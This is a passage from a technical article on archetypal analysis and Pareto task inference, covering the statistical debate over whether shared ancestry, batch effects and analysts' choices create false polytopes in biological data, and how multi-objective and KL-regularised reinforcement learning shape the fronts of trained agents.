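Because archetypes must be mixtures of the measured animals, a population with few specialists gives corners too close to the middle. Schäfer and colleagues therefore relax this rule by multiplying each archetype's position by a factor between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. If the analyst has first shifted the data so that their average is at zero, a factor above 1 moves the archetype directly away from the average. In the example, (6, 0) differs from the average by (4, −2). With $\delta = 0.5$, that difference can grow to (6, −3), so the corner can move as far as (8, −1). The new corner may recover a specialist that nobody sampled, or it may describe an impossible animal, such as one with a negative length.

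The opposite problem is extreme points that do not belong in the data. Suppose an eighth animal is added and a typing error puts it at (60, 0) instead of (6, 0). The best triangle now has corners at (0, 0), (60, 0) and (0, 6), and the fit is still perfect because all the animals lie inside. But the real specialist at (6, 0) is now described as a mixture of 90 per cent (0, 0) and 10 per cent the mistake. Eugster and Leisch (2010), in *Weighted and Robust Archetypal Analysis*, warn that a single outlier can ruin a solution, and they adapt the algorithm to give such points less influence. In a population of trained agents, one failed training run could have the same effect.

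The units also affect the fit, because the method adds up squared errors across all traits. If one trait is in millimetres and another in metres, the first will dominate. *Subarchetypal Analysis* (2026) recommends first putting traits with different units on a common scale. Cutler and Breiman rescaled the head and air pollution data but not the temperature curves from a fusion reactor, and they leave the choice to the analyst.

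### How many corners?

Minimising the error cannot determine $K$, because adding archetypes never makes the best possible fit worse. Schäfer and colleagues instead choose $K$ by combining three criteria.

The most common measure is the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the RSS divided by the total squared distance of the data from their average. For the seven animals, this share is 0 with one archetype, 70 per cent with two and 100 per cent with three. The analyst plots the share against $K$ and looks for an "elbow" where the curve flattens.

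An information criterion replaces the judgement by eye with a penalty for extra archetypes. Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis*, give one as

$$v(K) = \ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{N D}\right) + \frac{2(2K-1)}{\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_{\hat X}\, \Sigma_X^{-1}\right)},$$

where $N$ is the number of animals and $D$ the number of traits. $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_{\hat X}$ are the covariance matrices of the data and of their reconstruction, and the trace, tr, comes to $D$ when the reconstruction is perfect. The logarithm falls as the fit improves, while the other term usually rises with $K$. The best $K$ is the one with the lowest total.

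Bootstrap stability measures how much the corners depend on which animals were sampled. The analyst draws many new samples from the data, with some animals appearing more than once and others not at all, and refits the archetypes to each one. If a corner moves a lot between samples, it probably depends on a few individuals.

The criteria for choosing $K$ can disagree. When Schäfer and colleagues analysed about 147,000 connective-tissue cells from 42 human hearts, variance explained and the information criterion supported four archetypes, but one of the four moved widely between bootstrap samples, so they chose three. Alcacer and colleagues note that no method for choosing $K$ is universally accepted.

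Too many corners also make the weights ambiguous. In a square with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2), the point (1, 1) is half (0, 0) and half (2, 2). It is also half (2, 0) and half (0, 2), or a quarter of each corner. In general, a point in $D$ dimensions can be described with at most $D + 1$ corners, and when there are more, different sets of weights can give the same point. If the corners stood for an agent's goals, nobody could tell from the agent's position alone which mixture of goals it had. In a simplex, each point has only one set of weights. Schäfer and colleagues avoid the problem by using each cell's distance from each corner, which is always well defined.

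### Corners in a cloud that has none

Archetypal analysis returns as many corners as the analyst asks for, whatever the shape of the data. Cutler and Breiman showed this with artificial data. They drew 1,000 points from a two-dimensional bell curve, which forms an oval cloud with no corners. They then discarded the outermost points and fitted four archetypes. They repeated this 100 times with new points, and almost every time the archetypes fell near the four ends of the oval's long and short axes.

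In the experiment, these false corners appeared in roughly the same places each time Cutler and Breiman drew new data, so bootstrap stability alone cannot establish that a population has real corners. *Geometry of the Gene Expression Space of Individual Cells* reports that, in one set of intestinal cells, archetypes changed less under resampling than k-means clusters did. That is a good reason to describe those cells with archetypes rather than clusters, but it is only weak evidence that the cells fill a polytope.

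### From corners to tasks

Pareto task inference adds a test of how well the shape fits the data and a search for what its corners represent. Scarlatti and colleagues followed the method's four usual steps in their study of chronic pain: reduce the number of dimensions, locate the archetypes, test the fit, and look for features that are unusually common near each corner.

Analysts normally reduce the data's dimensions with PCA. Scarlatti and colleagues kept one dimension fewer than the number of archetypes, so three archetypes always formed a triangle on a plane. Schäfer and colleagues chose the number of dimensions by comparing the data with copies in which they had shuffled each gene's values separately among the cells, destroying any relation between genes. They kept only the components that explained clearly more variation in the real data than in the copies, which left 16 components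 for the heart cells.

An analyst can locate the archetypes with archetypal analysis, which fits a polytope inside the data, or with an algorithm that fits a simplex around the data. Scarlatti and colleagues used SISAL, an algorithm of the second kind.

The test of fit uses the t-ratio, which is the area of the fitted polytope divided by the area of the data's convex hull. In more than two dimensions, the ratio uses volumes, as in *Tumor diversity and the trade-off between universal cancer tasks*. A t-ratio close to 1 means a good fit. The smallest triangle that encloses a round disc has a t-ratio of about 1.65. If the polytope lies inside the data, as in standard archetypal analysis, the ratio cannot exceed 1, and the largest triangle inside a disc has a t-ratio of only 0.41.

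To estimate how close to 1 the t-ratio would come for a population without corners, ParTI shuffles the data, usually 1,000 times. Each shuffle keeps the set of values on every principal component but reassigns them at random among the individuals. ParTI then fits a new polytope to the shuffled data and calculates its t-ratio. The p-value is again the share of shuffled data sets that fit better than the real one.

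Shuffling destroys the dependence between principal components, which are always uncorrelated but can still depend on each other. The seven animals are an example. In steps along (1, −1) and (1, 1), the specialist at (6, 0) has coordinates (3, 1), the one at (0, 6) has (−3, 1) and the one at (0, 0) has (0, −2). The animals furthest out along (1, −1) all have positive values along (1, 1), and this dependence gives the cloud its triangular shape. A shuffle might combine 3 with −2, which puts an animal at (3, −3), far outside the original triangle. A low p-value therefore means that the components depend on each other in a way that makes the data more like a polytope than independent components would. It does not identify the cause of the dependence, and critics dispute whether such shuffles are a fair comparison when the individuals are related.

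Analysts often run the test more than once. *Tumor diversity* describes trying three, four and five archetypes for each type of cancer and keeping the smallest number with a p-value below 0.01. Crowley and colleagues started with five dimensions and worked down to two, stopping when they found a significant fit. Each attempt is another chance to get a low p-value by luck. Crowley and colleagues also left out any data set with fewer than 50 cells, because 50 had been enough to detect a polytope in earlier simulations. That figure is a rough guide to how many agents a similar study would need to train.

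Researchers use the last step, enrichment analysis, to guess the tasks. In the standard procedure, the software ranks individuals by their distance from a corner and divides them into groups of, for example, 10 per cent each. It then tests whether a feature is higher in the nearest group than in the rest, and corrects the p-values for the number of features tested. For liver cells, Schäfer and colleagues used a faster method based on weighted averages. One of their four archetypes had high activity in genes for breaking down drugs, and another in genes for processing fats.

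They then compared these archetypes with a separate map of gene activity in liver tissue. The drug-processing archetype matched cells near the central vein, and the fat-processing one matched cells near the vessels that bring blood in, as biologists expected from earlier work. This check is stronger evidence than the list of genes, because the algorithm found the archetypes from gene activity without any information about the cells' locations.

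### Curved versions and their cost

All these methods assume straight edges, but fronts can bend when tasks depend on different traits. Non-linear versions of archetypal analysis train a neural network to map the data into a new space, called a latent space, and look for the polytope there. The learned mapping can straighten a curved front.

It can also give corners to data that had none. Suppose we choose three evenly spaced directions from the centre of a disc. We move points in those directions to twice their distance from the centre, leave points exactly halfway between the directions where they are, and stretch the rest by amounts in between. With the right amounts, the disc becomes an equilateral triangle. The map is continuous and reversible, so it loses no information about the points, but the corners come entirely from the choice of directions. Alcacer and colleagues say more generally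 that a sufficiently flexible network can place almost any observations at the corners of the latent shape.

In deep archetypal analysis, Keller and colleagues fix the archetypes at the corners of a simplex before training, because the latent space has no natural frame of reference. They then train a network to arrange the data around these corners. The network must also learn to predict a further property of each item, called side information. With the same set of small molecules, they got different archetypes when this property was heat capacity than when it was the band gap, a measure of the energy needed to excite a molecule's electrons. They see this as an advantage because the analyst can decide what "typical" should mean, but it is a drawback for someone trying to discover an unknown set of tasks, since the choice of property partly determines the result.

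Schäfer and colleagues therefore use only linear methods, so that their archetypes remain extremes of the original traits. An analyst who needs a curved fit could at least put shuffled data through the same training. If the network turned the shuffled data into an equally good triangle, the triangle in the real data would mean little.

Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The Polytopal Neural Network*, build the polytope into the network. At chosen layers, the network replaces its internal representation of an image with a mixture of a few learned archetypes, and the next layer receives only that mixture. The mixture weights therefore describe information that the network uses. As in ordinary archetypal analysis, these weights are not always unique. They are unique if the archetypes are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as archetypes.

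Accuracy fell slightly, from 81.2 to 78.6 per cent, on ImageNet-1k, a test with 1,000 categories of images. It barely changed, from 94.47 to 94.46 per cent, on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. In one type of network, removing the archetype with the largest weight changed more predictions than removing one at random, which suggests that the weights reflect what matters for the output. But Wedenborg and colleagues imposed the polytope, so their results do not show that networks form one on their own. Their networks also classified or reconstructed data rather than choosing actions for reward.

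## The case that shared ancestry and analysts' choices produce the same shapes

The p-values for the finches, ants and bats come from a test that treats every data point as independent. Edelaar objected in 2013 that this assumption is probably wrong for most of the examples and possibly for all. Two ground finches of the same species have similar beaks because they share recent ancestors, so the second bird adds little evidence about which beaks evolution can produce. Treating such birds as independent, which statisticians call pseudoreplication, makes chance patterns look significant. The finches belong to six species, so on this argument they supply at most six independent points, too few to establish a triangle.

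Shoval and colleagues answered with new tests in their *Response to comment* (2013). According to Sun and Zhang, Shoval's team shuffled the finches' original measurements instead of the principal components. The first two components left more variation unexplained in the shuffled data than in the real data, so the real finches lie unusually close to a plane.

Sun and Zhang correctly reply that almost any biological data would pass this test, because traits such as beak length and depth tend to increase together. The test supports the claim that finches vary in few dimensions, but not that their traits form a triangle, because a round cloud of points on a plane would pass just as well.

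### How random drift makes corners

Suppose three species split from one another long ago, and each has since given rise to thirty more. Their traits drift at random, without selection. The early drift carries the three ancestors to different places in trait space, and their descendants, which have had less time to diverge, cluster around those places. Three clusters form the corners of a triangle unless they lie in a line, and four form the corners of a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. A few old lineages can therefore produce a simplex even if selection for tasks played no part in shaping their traits.

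ParTI's shuffle does not guard against this. Suppose the three clumps lie at (2, 0), (−1, 1.7) and (−1, −1.7) on the first two principal components. The shuffle combines any first coordinate with any second one, so it also creates points such as (2, 1.7), and the shuffled data fill a rectangle. The smallest triangle around a rectangle has twice its area, which gives a t-ratio of 2. The real clumps, if they are tight, have a t-ratio close to 1, so they fit a triangle much better than the shuffled data do.

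Sun and Zhang measured how often such errors occur. They generated 100 random family trees of 100 species each and let 100 traits drift independently along the branches. With its default settings, ParTI found a significant front in 75 of the 100 data sets, with between three and seven corners. A sound test at the 5 per cent level would have found about five. They repeated the simulation with star-shaped trees, in which every species branches directly from a single ancestor, so all are equally related. ParTI found no significant fronts, so unequal relatedness caused the errors, not drift itself.

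Alon's group had suggested distrusting a polytope if no feature was unusually common near its corners. To test this safeguard, Sun and Zhang let 100 yes-or-no traits drift along the same trees. In 72 of the 75 false fronts, every corner had at least one trait enriched only there. Close relatives tend to share whatever traits their ancestor had, so we would expect shared ancestry to produce enrichment too.

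Adler and colleagues reply that researchers treat archetypes as hypotheses and test them with independent experiments, which Sun and Zhang mostly ignore. In one case, the genes near a corner suggested that some fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue, also show fragments of invaders to immune cells. New experiments confirmed that these fibroblasts make the necessary protein complex, both in living animals and in culture. The analysis led to a real discovery, but the experiments confirmed what the cells at the corner make, not that they do this job better than other fibroblasts or that the job competes with another one. Sun and Zhang had already made this point about checks on enriched features.

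The objection also applies to the recent atlas of human cells. Crowley and colleagues argue that the polytopes did not arise from statistical noise, because all 864 corners have enriched genes, but they cite neither Sun and Zhang nor the reply. Analysing each donor, tissue and cell type separately does not remove the effect of ancestry, because cells within one tissue are related through cell division, and Sun and Zhang expect cells on nearby branches to resemble each other. Finding similar corners in different people does not rule out ancestry either, since human bodies develop in similar ways and similar cell lineages could recur too.

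### Shuffles that keep the family tree

A fairer test would compare the real species with artificial ones that have the same family tree but no trade-off. Mikami and Iwasaki (2021) proposed the first such test in *The flipping t-ratio test*. It uses the tree to estimate ancestors' traits, then generates artificial data that preserve the contrasts (the differences between sister branches, adjusted for the time since they split). When they applied it to earlier data sets, including Darwin's ground finches, the triangles were no longer significant.

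Adler and colleagues found a flaw in this test. It preserves the contrasts but not the range of each trait, and some of the artificial animals had values ten or more times beyond anything in the real data. In the ammonite data, the artificial triangles were on average 13 times as large as the real one. The t-ratio compares two areas, so size alone does not affect it, but outliers can. If three or four extreme points determine the convex hull, the hull is nearly a triangle, and the artificial data fit a triangle too well for the real data to fit better. Adler and colleagues also report that the test missed real polytopes in control data with a star-shaped tree, where ancestry could not have been responsible. A negative result from the flipping test is therefore weak evidence against a front.

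Their alternative, sibling swap, shuffles traits only between species that share an immediate ancestor. If two sister species have traits (2, 3) and (3, 1), swapping the second trait turns them into (2, 1) and (3, 3). The swap keeps every value and doesn't change the pair's average, so the older branches of the tree stay where they were. If a few old lineages created the triangle, it survives the swaps and the p-value is high. A low p-value means recent changes in the two traits combined to keep species inside the triangle more often than chance would. In simulations of drift, sibling swap rejected false triangles as reliably as the flipping test did.

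Adler and colleagues applied it to two data sets that had failed the flipping test. One comes from *The Mass-Longevity Triangle* (Szekely, Korem and colleagues, 2015), which plots 2,105 species of mammals and birds by body mass and longest recorded lifespan, both on logarithmic scales. Whales and elephants are at one corner of the triangle, shrews at another and bats at the third. A typical shrew weighs 4.5 grams and lives for about three years, while a bat of less than twice that weight can live for 29.

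Szekely and colleagues had checked the effect of ancestry themselves and found that it could not wholly explain a species' position in the triangle above the level of the family (all squirrels, for example, belong to one family). Sun and Zhang point out that drift or measurement error would also make the match between ancestry and position imperfect. Sibling swap is a better check because it tests the shape directly. The triangle passed (p = 0.024), as did the other data set, on ammonite shells (p = 0.012).

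These results answer Edelaar's objection for two data sets, but not for the finches, because the article gives no sibling-swap result for them. The finches' diets fit the corners, but nobody has shown that six related species would be unlikely to form a triangle by chance.

Alon's group designed sibling swap to defend its own findings, so it matters how the test performs when others use it. Koçillari, Cattelan and colleagues used it on 1,388 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians in *Tetrapod sperm length evolution in relation to body mass* (2024). The species form a triangle when plotted by body mass and sperm length. One corner has only amphibians, another has mostly birds and small mammals with long sperm, and the third has large mammals.

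Koçillari and colleagues cut the family tree at various dates and shuffled traits among all species that shared an ancestor at that date, whereas the original test swapped traits only between immediate siblings. The triangle was significant for every cut from 355 million to about 65 million years ago. With later cuts, which keep more of the tree intact and are closer to the original test, the p-value rose above 0.05.

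For those later dates they switched methods. They averaged the traits within each group of relatives and shuffled the averages among all the groups. The triangle was then significant again, and they conclude that ancestry does not undermine the result at any date. That does not follow, because the groups are themselves related, and the shuffle treats them as independent, which is the error Edelaar described. The first method's failure at later dates doesn't prove that ancestry made the triangle either. Shuffling changes the data less when the groups are smaller, so that test may have lost the power to detect a real front.

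| Data | Original shuffle | Flipping test | Sibling swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin's ground finches | p < 0.0001 | Not significant | No result given |
| Mass and longevity | p = 0.005 | Not significant | p = 0.024 |
| Ammonite shells | p = 0.01 to 0.02 in three periods | Not significant | p = 0.012 |
| Sperm length and body mass | p ≤ 0.001 | Not applied | Significant for cuts before about 65 million years ago, not for later ones |

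*Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy*, an article on modelling neurons, repeats the warning about related species but adds that a newer algorithm has addressed it. The sperm study suggests that the algorithm has not fully solved the problem, since the result can depend on how closely related the swapped species are.

### Shells that refilled the same triangle

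The best answer to the objection about ancestry comes from fossils. Ammonites and their relatives were sea animals with coiled shells, and mass extinctions nearly wiped them out several times. If the triangle formed by their shell shapes reflected lasting tasks, the descendants of the few survivors should have filled it again, whereas if it was an accident of ancestry, they should have formed a different shape.

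Tendler, Mayo and Alon (2015), in *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells*, tested this on 990 genera. They described each shell by $W$, the factor by which the spiral widens with each turn, and $D$, the ratio of its inner to its outer radius. Before the extinction about 359 million years ago, 113 genera filled a triangle. Five genera survived, and 386 later ones filled nearly the same triangle. Two genera survived the next great extinction, about 252 million years ago, and another 392 filled the triangle again. Tendler and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the area two triangles share by the total area the triangles cover, which gives 1 if they are identical. The three comparisons gave 0.84, 0.74 and 0.71.

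Sun and Zhang accept that this argument appears valid, but note that few other groups have the fossils needed to make it. They also take the ammonites' failure in the flipping test as a sign that even convincing evidence can mislead. Given the flaw in that test, the refilled triangle is stronger evidence than the test result.

Besides ancestry, geometric limits could help explain the triangle without a trade-off. $D$ cannot be negative, because it is a ratio of two lengths, and $W$ must be more than 1 in any shell that widens as it grows. The triangle's corners are at about $(D, W)$ = (0, 1), (0, 4.6) and (0.7, 1.35), so two of its sides run along or near these limits. The same limits would have applied to any later group of ammonites. The random triangles that Tendler and colleagues used for comparison could extend beyond them, which makes the overlap look more surprising than it is.

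The evidence for a trade-off therefore depends mostly on the third side, where shells with both a large $W$ and a large $D$ are missing. Beyond the curve $W = 1/D$, the turns of the spiral no longer overlap, which makes a shell weaker. Tendler and colleagues argue that this is not an absolute limit, since the ammonites' probable ancestors and some later ammonites crossed it. They also calculated that the shape with the most internal space for its shell material is at (0.67, 1), close to one corner, and that the shape that grows fastest in their model is at (0.12, 4.44), near another. Earlier experiments with plexiglass models had found the least drag near (0, 1), the remaining corner.

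These calculations go further than the studies of finches, ants, bats and cells because they estimate performance. However, Tendler and colleagues looked for tasks after finding the corners, and they chose rapid growth from several candidates for the third corner. The result is also less tidy when the shape of the shell's opening is added as a third dimension. The genera then filled a pyramid with five corners, and the ammonites that lived after the last extinction refilled only part of it. Tendler and colleagues suggest that the tasks at the two corners they did not refill had become less important.

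### Subpopulations and clusters

Members of a single species can also be unequally related. Sun and Zhang simulated people from three populations with a history like that of Africans, Europeans and Asians, including some migration between them. Each person had 100 traits, each the sum of random effects from genetic variants, and no trait affected survival. ParTI found a significant triangle more than 95 per cent of the time, and each corner corresponded to one population. When Sun and Zhang raised migration tenfold, none of 100 data sets gave a significant triangle. But in 39 of them each corner was still enriched for a different population, so a larger sample might have brought the false triangles back.

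Adler and colleagues doubt that this simulation, in which the people form three separate clusters, resembles the data in published studies. They tested the concern on gene activity in tumours from people of different ancestries. This time they shuffled traits only within each ancestry group, which would leave a triangle intact if the groups had created it. The shuffle destroyed the triangle for one type of brain tumour (p < 0.001). It changed almost nothing in Sun and Zhang's simulated people (p = 0.09), so the test correctly gave no support to that triangle.

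A variant of the method does not require known ancestry. The analyst divides the data into as many clusters as there are corners, with a standard method such as k-means, and shuffles the data within each cluster. The data on tumours, ammonites and life histories passed this test, but the data on simulated people failed it.

For the tumours, this convincingly answers the concern about ancestry. It is less clear how well the control works in general, because a p-value of 0.09 from one simulated data set is little evidence of how often the control would fail over a hundred of them. Adler and colleagues also concede that some kinds of structure could produce a polytope without forming clusters. One example would be a population that spreads gradually from one ancestral type to another.

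### A triangle in yeast that nobody expected

Sun and Zhang also looked for a false front in real data. They used measurements of gene activity in 1,484 yeast strains, each with a different gene deleted in the laboratory. The strains had not had time to adapt to the loss, so they should not lie on a Pareto front. ParTI nevertheless found a triangle (p = 0.002), with corners that seemed to represent energy production in mitochondria, carbohydrate processing, and protein production.

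The original experimenters had measured a sample of normal yeast alongside each deletion strain. These 1,484 samples all came from the same normal strain, yet they also formed a significant triangle, with much the same corners. The positions of the deletion strains on the first principal component had a correlation of 0.96 with those of their normal partners. The triangle therefore had little to do with the deleted genes. Sun and Zhang attribute it at least partly to batch effects, differences that arise because researchers process samples on different occasions.

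Adler and colleagues offer another explanation. Conditions vary slightly from one batch to the next, and yeast evolved to adjust its genes to such changes. The normal samples may therefore lie on a real front, with each batch at a different point. They also analysed the 703 deletion strains that clearly differed from their normal partners, and found no triangle (p = 0.64). This supports their explanation, since the strains most affected by a deletion are the least likely to be well adapted.

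The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and Adler and colleagues would want further experiments before publishing it. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because a triangle in a data set that critics chose as a negative control could then count as support for the theory. Both sides agree that the triangle probably reflects differences between batches. An analyst who did not know about the batches would have interpreted the corners as tasks that distinguish the strains.

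### How free choices inflate the error rate

Before running ParTI, an analyst has to decide which traits to keep, how to rescale them, how many dimensions to use and which algorithm should fit the shape. If each analysis of random data has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in ten independent tries is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40 .$$

Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the exact figure varies, but the risk of a false front grows in a similar way as more analyses are tried. Sun and Zhang drew random traits for 1,000 unrelated individuals, then made 40 versions of each data set by keeping only the traits with the highest averages or the widest spread, at ten cutoffs, with and without rescaling. A single analysis gave a false front in 4 per cent of cases, while at least one of the 40 versions did so in 81 per cent.

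Their own yeast triangle became significant only after they had tried a couple of ways of preparing the data. They also point to choices in published work. One study of breast cancer by Alon's group kept the normal tissue samples, while another study of the same data removed them. Szekely and colleagues removed the outermost species from the mass-longevity data before locating the corners, explaining that the first removal moved the whale corner by about 17 per cent of the triangle's long side, but further removals moved it by only about 3 per cent.

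Adler and colleagues object that Sun and Zhang show no evidence of such a search in any particular publication, and that the same simulation would discredit any method that requires data preparation. They say that ParTI researchers used standard methods and published only results that held up when they tried other reasonable choices.

They are right that the simulation shows what could happen, not what did. A triangle that appears under every reasonable choice is much better evidence than one that appears under a single choice. But readers cannot see the analyses that researchers dropped, so they have to trust that the triangle did appear under every reasonable choice. Sun and Zhang suggest that researchers publish their plan before they see the data, which would remove the doubt. Researchers can also correct for some choices afterwards. Crowley and colleagues tried several numbers of dimensions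 for each set of cells, but they included the p-values from all the attempts when they estimated how many of their results were false.

### Trained networks as relatives

Neural networks can be related much as species are. Developers often fine-tune an already trained network, meaning they train it further on a new task. Two networks fine-tuned from the same starting point keep its tendencies, such as a robot leading with its left leg, unless the further training removes them. Sun and Zhang studied only organisms, but they note that ancestry matters in their simulations because it makes some individuals more alike than others, and that many other causes could do the same. The argument therefore extends to any population in which some agents are more alike than others.

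The loss of evidence can be large. Suppose that a researcher fine-tunes 100 agents from each of three starting networks, and that a trait has a correlation of 0.9 between agents with the same start. For estimating the average of that trait, $n$ agents in groups of $m$ with correlation $\rho$ are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{300}{1 + 99 \times 0.9} \approx 3.3$$

independent agents. If the three starting networks also behave differently from one another, the 300 agents form three clumps like those of the drifting species. ParTI would probably report a triangle, and each corner would be enriched for the habits of one starting network.

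Batches of training runs resemble subpopulations. Agents trained in the same week may share a version of the simulator, a setting that someone later changed, or a bug. Differences in how researchers measure the agents can have the same effect, as the normal yeast samples suggest. A researcher may also train one batch for speed, one for saving energy and one for jumping. The agents may then form three clumps whose corners match real tasks, but that would not show that the tasks compete, because a single agent trained on all three rewards might do as well at each task as the specialists.

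Researchers who work with agents have two advantages over biologists. Biologists have to reconstruct the family tree of a group of species and may get it wrong, but training records can show exactly which network came from which, so researchers can run shuffles that respect ancestry without guessing at the tree. They can also start every agent from its own random weights, which gives the population a star-shaped tree, the case in which Sun and Zhang found no false fronts. This is practical for small simulated robots, but training one of the largest models from scratch is so expensive that a population of a hundred would almost certainly consist of relatives.

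## Whether the geometric argument applies to reinforcement learning

The biologists' theorem needs four assumptions, and two of them carry over to trained agents fairly easily. If a trainer gives every reward a positive weight, doing better at any task counts in the agent's favour. Training that runs long enough also removes policies that others outperform. The two doubtful assumptions are that each task has a single best phenotype, and that performance declines with distance from that phenotype, measured the same way for every task. Whether these two hold depends on how researchers train the agents and which traits they measure.

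### Training on a weighted sum of rewards

An agent's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, where a state is one of the situations the agent can be in. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it for a policy $\pi$ as

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do in the return. To get the return for reward $i$, we multiply each occupancy by the reward for that action in that state and add up the results:

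$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, r_i(s,a).$$

The return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. An agent whose occupancies are halfway between those of two others also has returns halfway between theirs.

In the biological model, performance peaks at an archetype and falls in every direction away from it. A linear function instead keeps rising in one direction up to the limit of what any policy can do, so the best policies have occupancies on the boundary of the possible set. That set is a polytope, the convex hull of the occupancies of the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

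Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the achievable returns form a polytope too, with a deterministic policy at each corner. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step.) They assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a nonzero chance of starting in each state. Luo and Pappas (2026) prove a similar result in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* for agents judged by their average cost per step, provided that the long-run behaviour of each fixed policy doesn't depend on the starting state.

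For example, suppose a robot crosses road, grass and sand, which come up at random and equally often, and can walk or sprint on each. Compared with walking, sprinting adds 3 units of speed on road, 2 on grass and 1 on sand, and uses 1, 2 and 3 more units of energy. If speed has weight $w$ and energy $1-w$, sprinting on road is better than walking when $3w > 1-w$, or $w > 0.25$. The thresholds for grass and sand are 0.5 and 0.75. The table shows the average effect over three steps.

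| Weight on speed | Where the best robot sprints | Speed gained | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Road | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Road and grass | 5 | 3 |
| Above 0.75 | Everywhere | 6 | 6 |

According to the biologists' theorem, the front for two tasks should be a line between the two specialists. Suppose the robot's traits are the shares of time it sprints on each of three kinds of ground. The energy specialist is at (0, 0, 0) and the speed specialist is at (1, 1, 1). A robot halfway along the line sprints half the time on every ground, which gains 3 units of speed for 3 units of energy. A robot that sprints only on road gains the same speed for 1 unit of energy, so the halfway robot is not on the front.

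The best compromises instead follow three edges of a cube, from (0, 0, 0) through (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1). These four points are the corners of a tetrahedron, so an analyst who ran ParTI on such robots would probably infer four tasks, when there are only two.

The number of corners depends on the number of situations in which the agent must choose between the tasks. With twenty kinds of ground, each with its own exchange rate between speed and energy, the same two rewards would give 21 corners. In Luo and Pappas's application, a sensor with limited energy decides when to transmit its readings, and each corner of the front is a threshold rule for transmitting. These corners are different values of one threshold, so they do not correspond to separate tasks.

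Neighbouring corners in the robot example differ only in what the robot does on one kind of ground. Li and colleagues prove that neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state. If two policies differ in several states, mixing them state by state usually traces a curve of returns, which cannot be an edge of a polytope. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as road and grass having exactly the same exchange rate, so that the robot switches on both at once. An environment with eight states and seven actions has 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but only 8 × 6 = 48 of them differ from a given policy in exactly one state. Li and colleagues' algorithm uses this to trace the whole front from corner to corner.

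As the training weights change, the agents' strategies jump between these corners. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable weighted return is piecewise linear in the weights. For the robot, this return is the largest of $0$, $4w-1$, $8w-3$ and $12w-6$, up to a constant factor. The best policy stays the same along each straight piece and changes abruptly where two pieces meet. A hundred robots trained with evenly spaced weights would form four clumps of about 25.

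Pallasdies, Norton and colleagues (2021) report a similar pattern in *Neural Optimization*, a review of trade-offs in nervous systems. They compared five simulations of an electric fish's discharges by two kinds of energy use. As the weight on one of them rose, the best simulation changed at 0.357 and again at 0.708. Here too, the jumps came from choosing among a finite set of options.

Some good compromises never appear in such a population. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) points out that weighted sums can miss undominated choices if policies must be deterministic. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions with rewards of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.9, 0.9). Neither of the first two actions dominates the third. But if the weights sum to 1, the third action always scores 0.9 and at least one of the others scores 1 or more, so no weighting selects the third.

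Trainers can get agents between the corners by scoring them with something other than a weighted sum. Luo and Pappas prove that if the score improves whenever any objective improves, the best policy lies on the front and mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. For example, if the score includes a heavy penalty for any speed gain below 4, the best robot sprints on all of the road and half of the grass. Such scores are closer to biology, where fitness can be any increasing function of performance. They allow agents to lie along the edges of the path, but the path still bends at every corner.

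Real robots have joint angles that vary continuously, so these theorems about finite environments do not strictly apply to them. In the example, as the number of kinds of ground grows, the jumps shrink and the path approaches a smooth curve, but it never becomes a straight line.

### Training with a penalty for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models often add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference policy, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Without one, the model may chase high rewards at the expense of the quality of its answers. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

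$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} .$$

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. In the simplest case the agent takes a single action $y$, which for a language model can be a complete answer to a prompt. An agent with policy $q$ then tries to maximise

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define $\pi^*$ by raising the reference probability of each action according to its reward:

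$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} .$$

$Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into $J(q)$ gives

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows. The divergence is zero only when $q = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy.

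This restores both of the doubtful assumptions. Each reward has one best policy, and performance falls in proportion to the divergence from that policy, which is the same measure for every reward. But KL divergence is not an ordinary distance, since $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ usually differs from $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, so the best compromises need not lie on a straight line in the probabilities. To see where they do lie, put the weighted reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$ into the formula for $\pi^*$ and take logarithms:

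$$\log \pi_w(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i w_i\, r_i(y) - \log Z_w .$$

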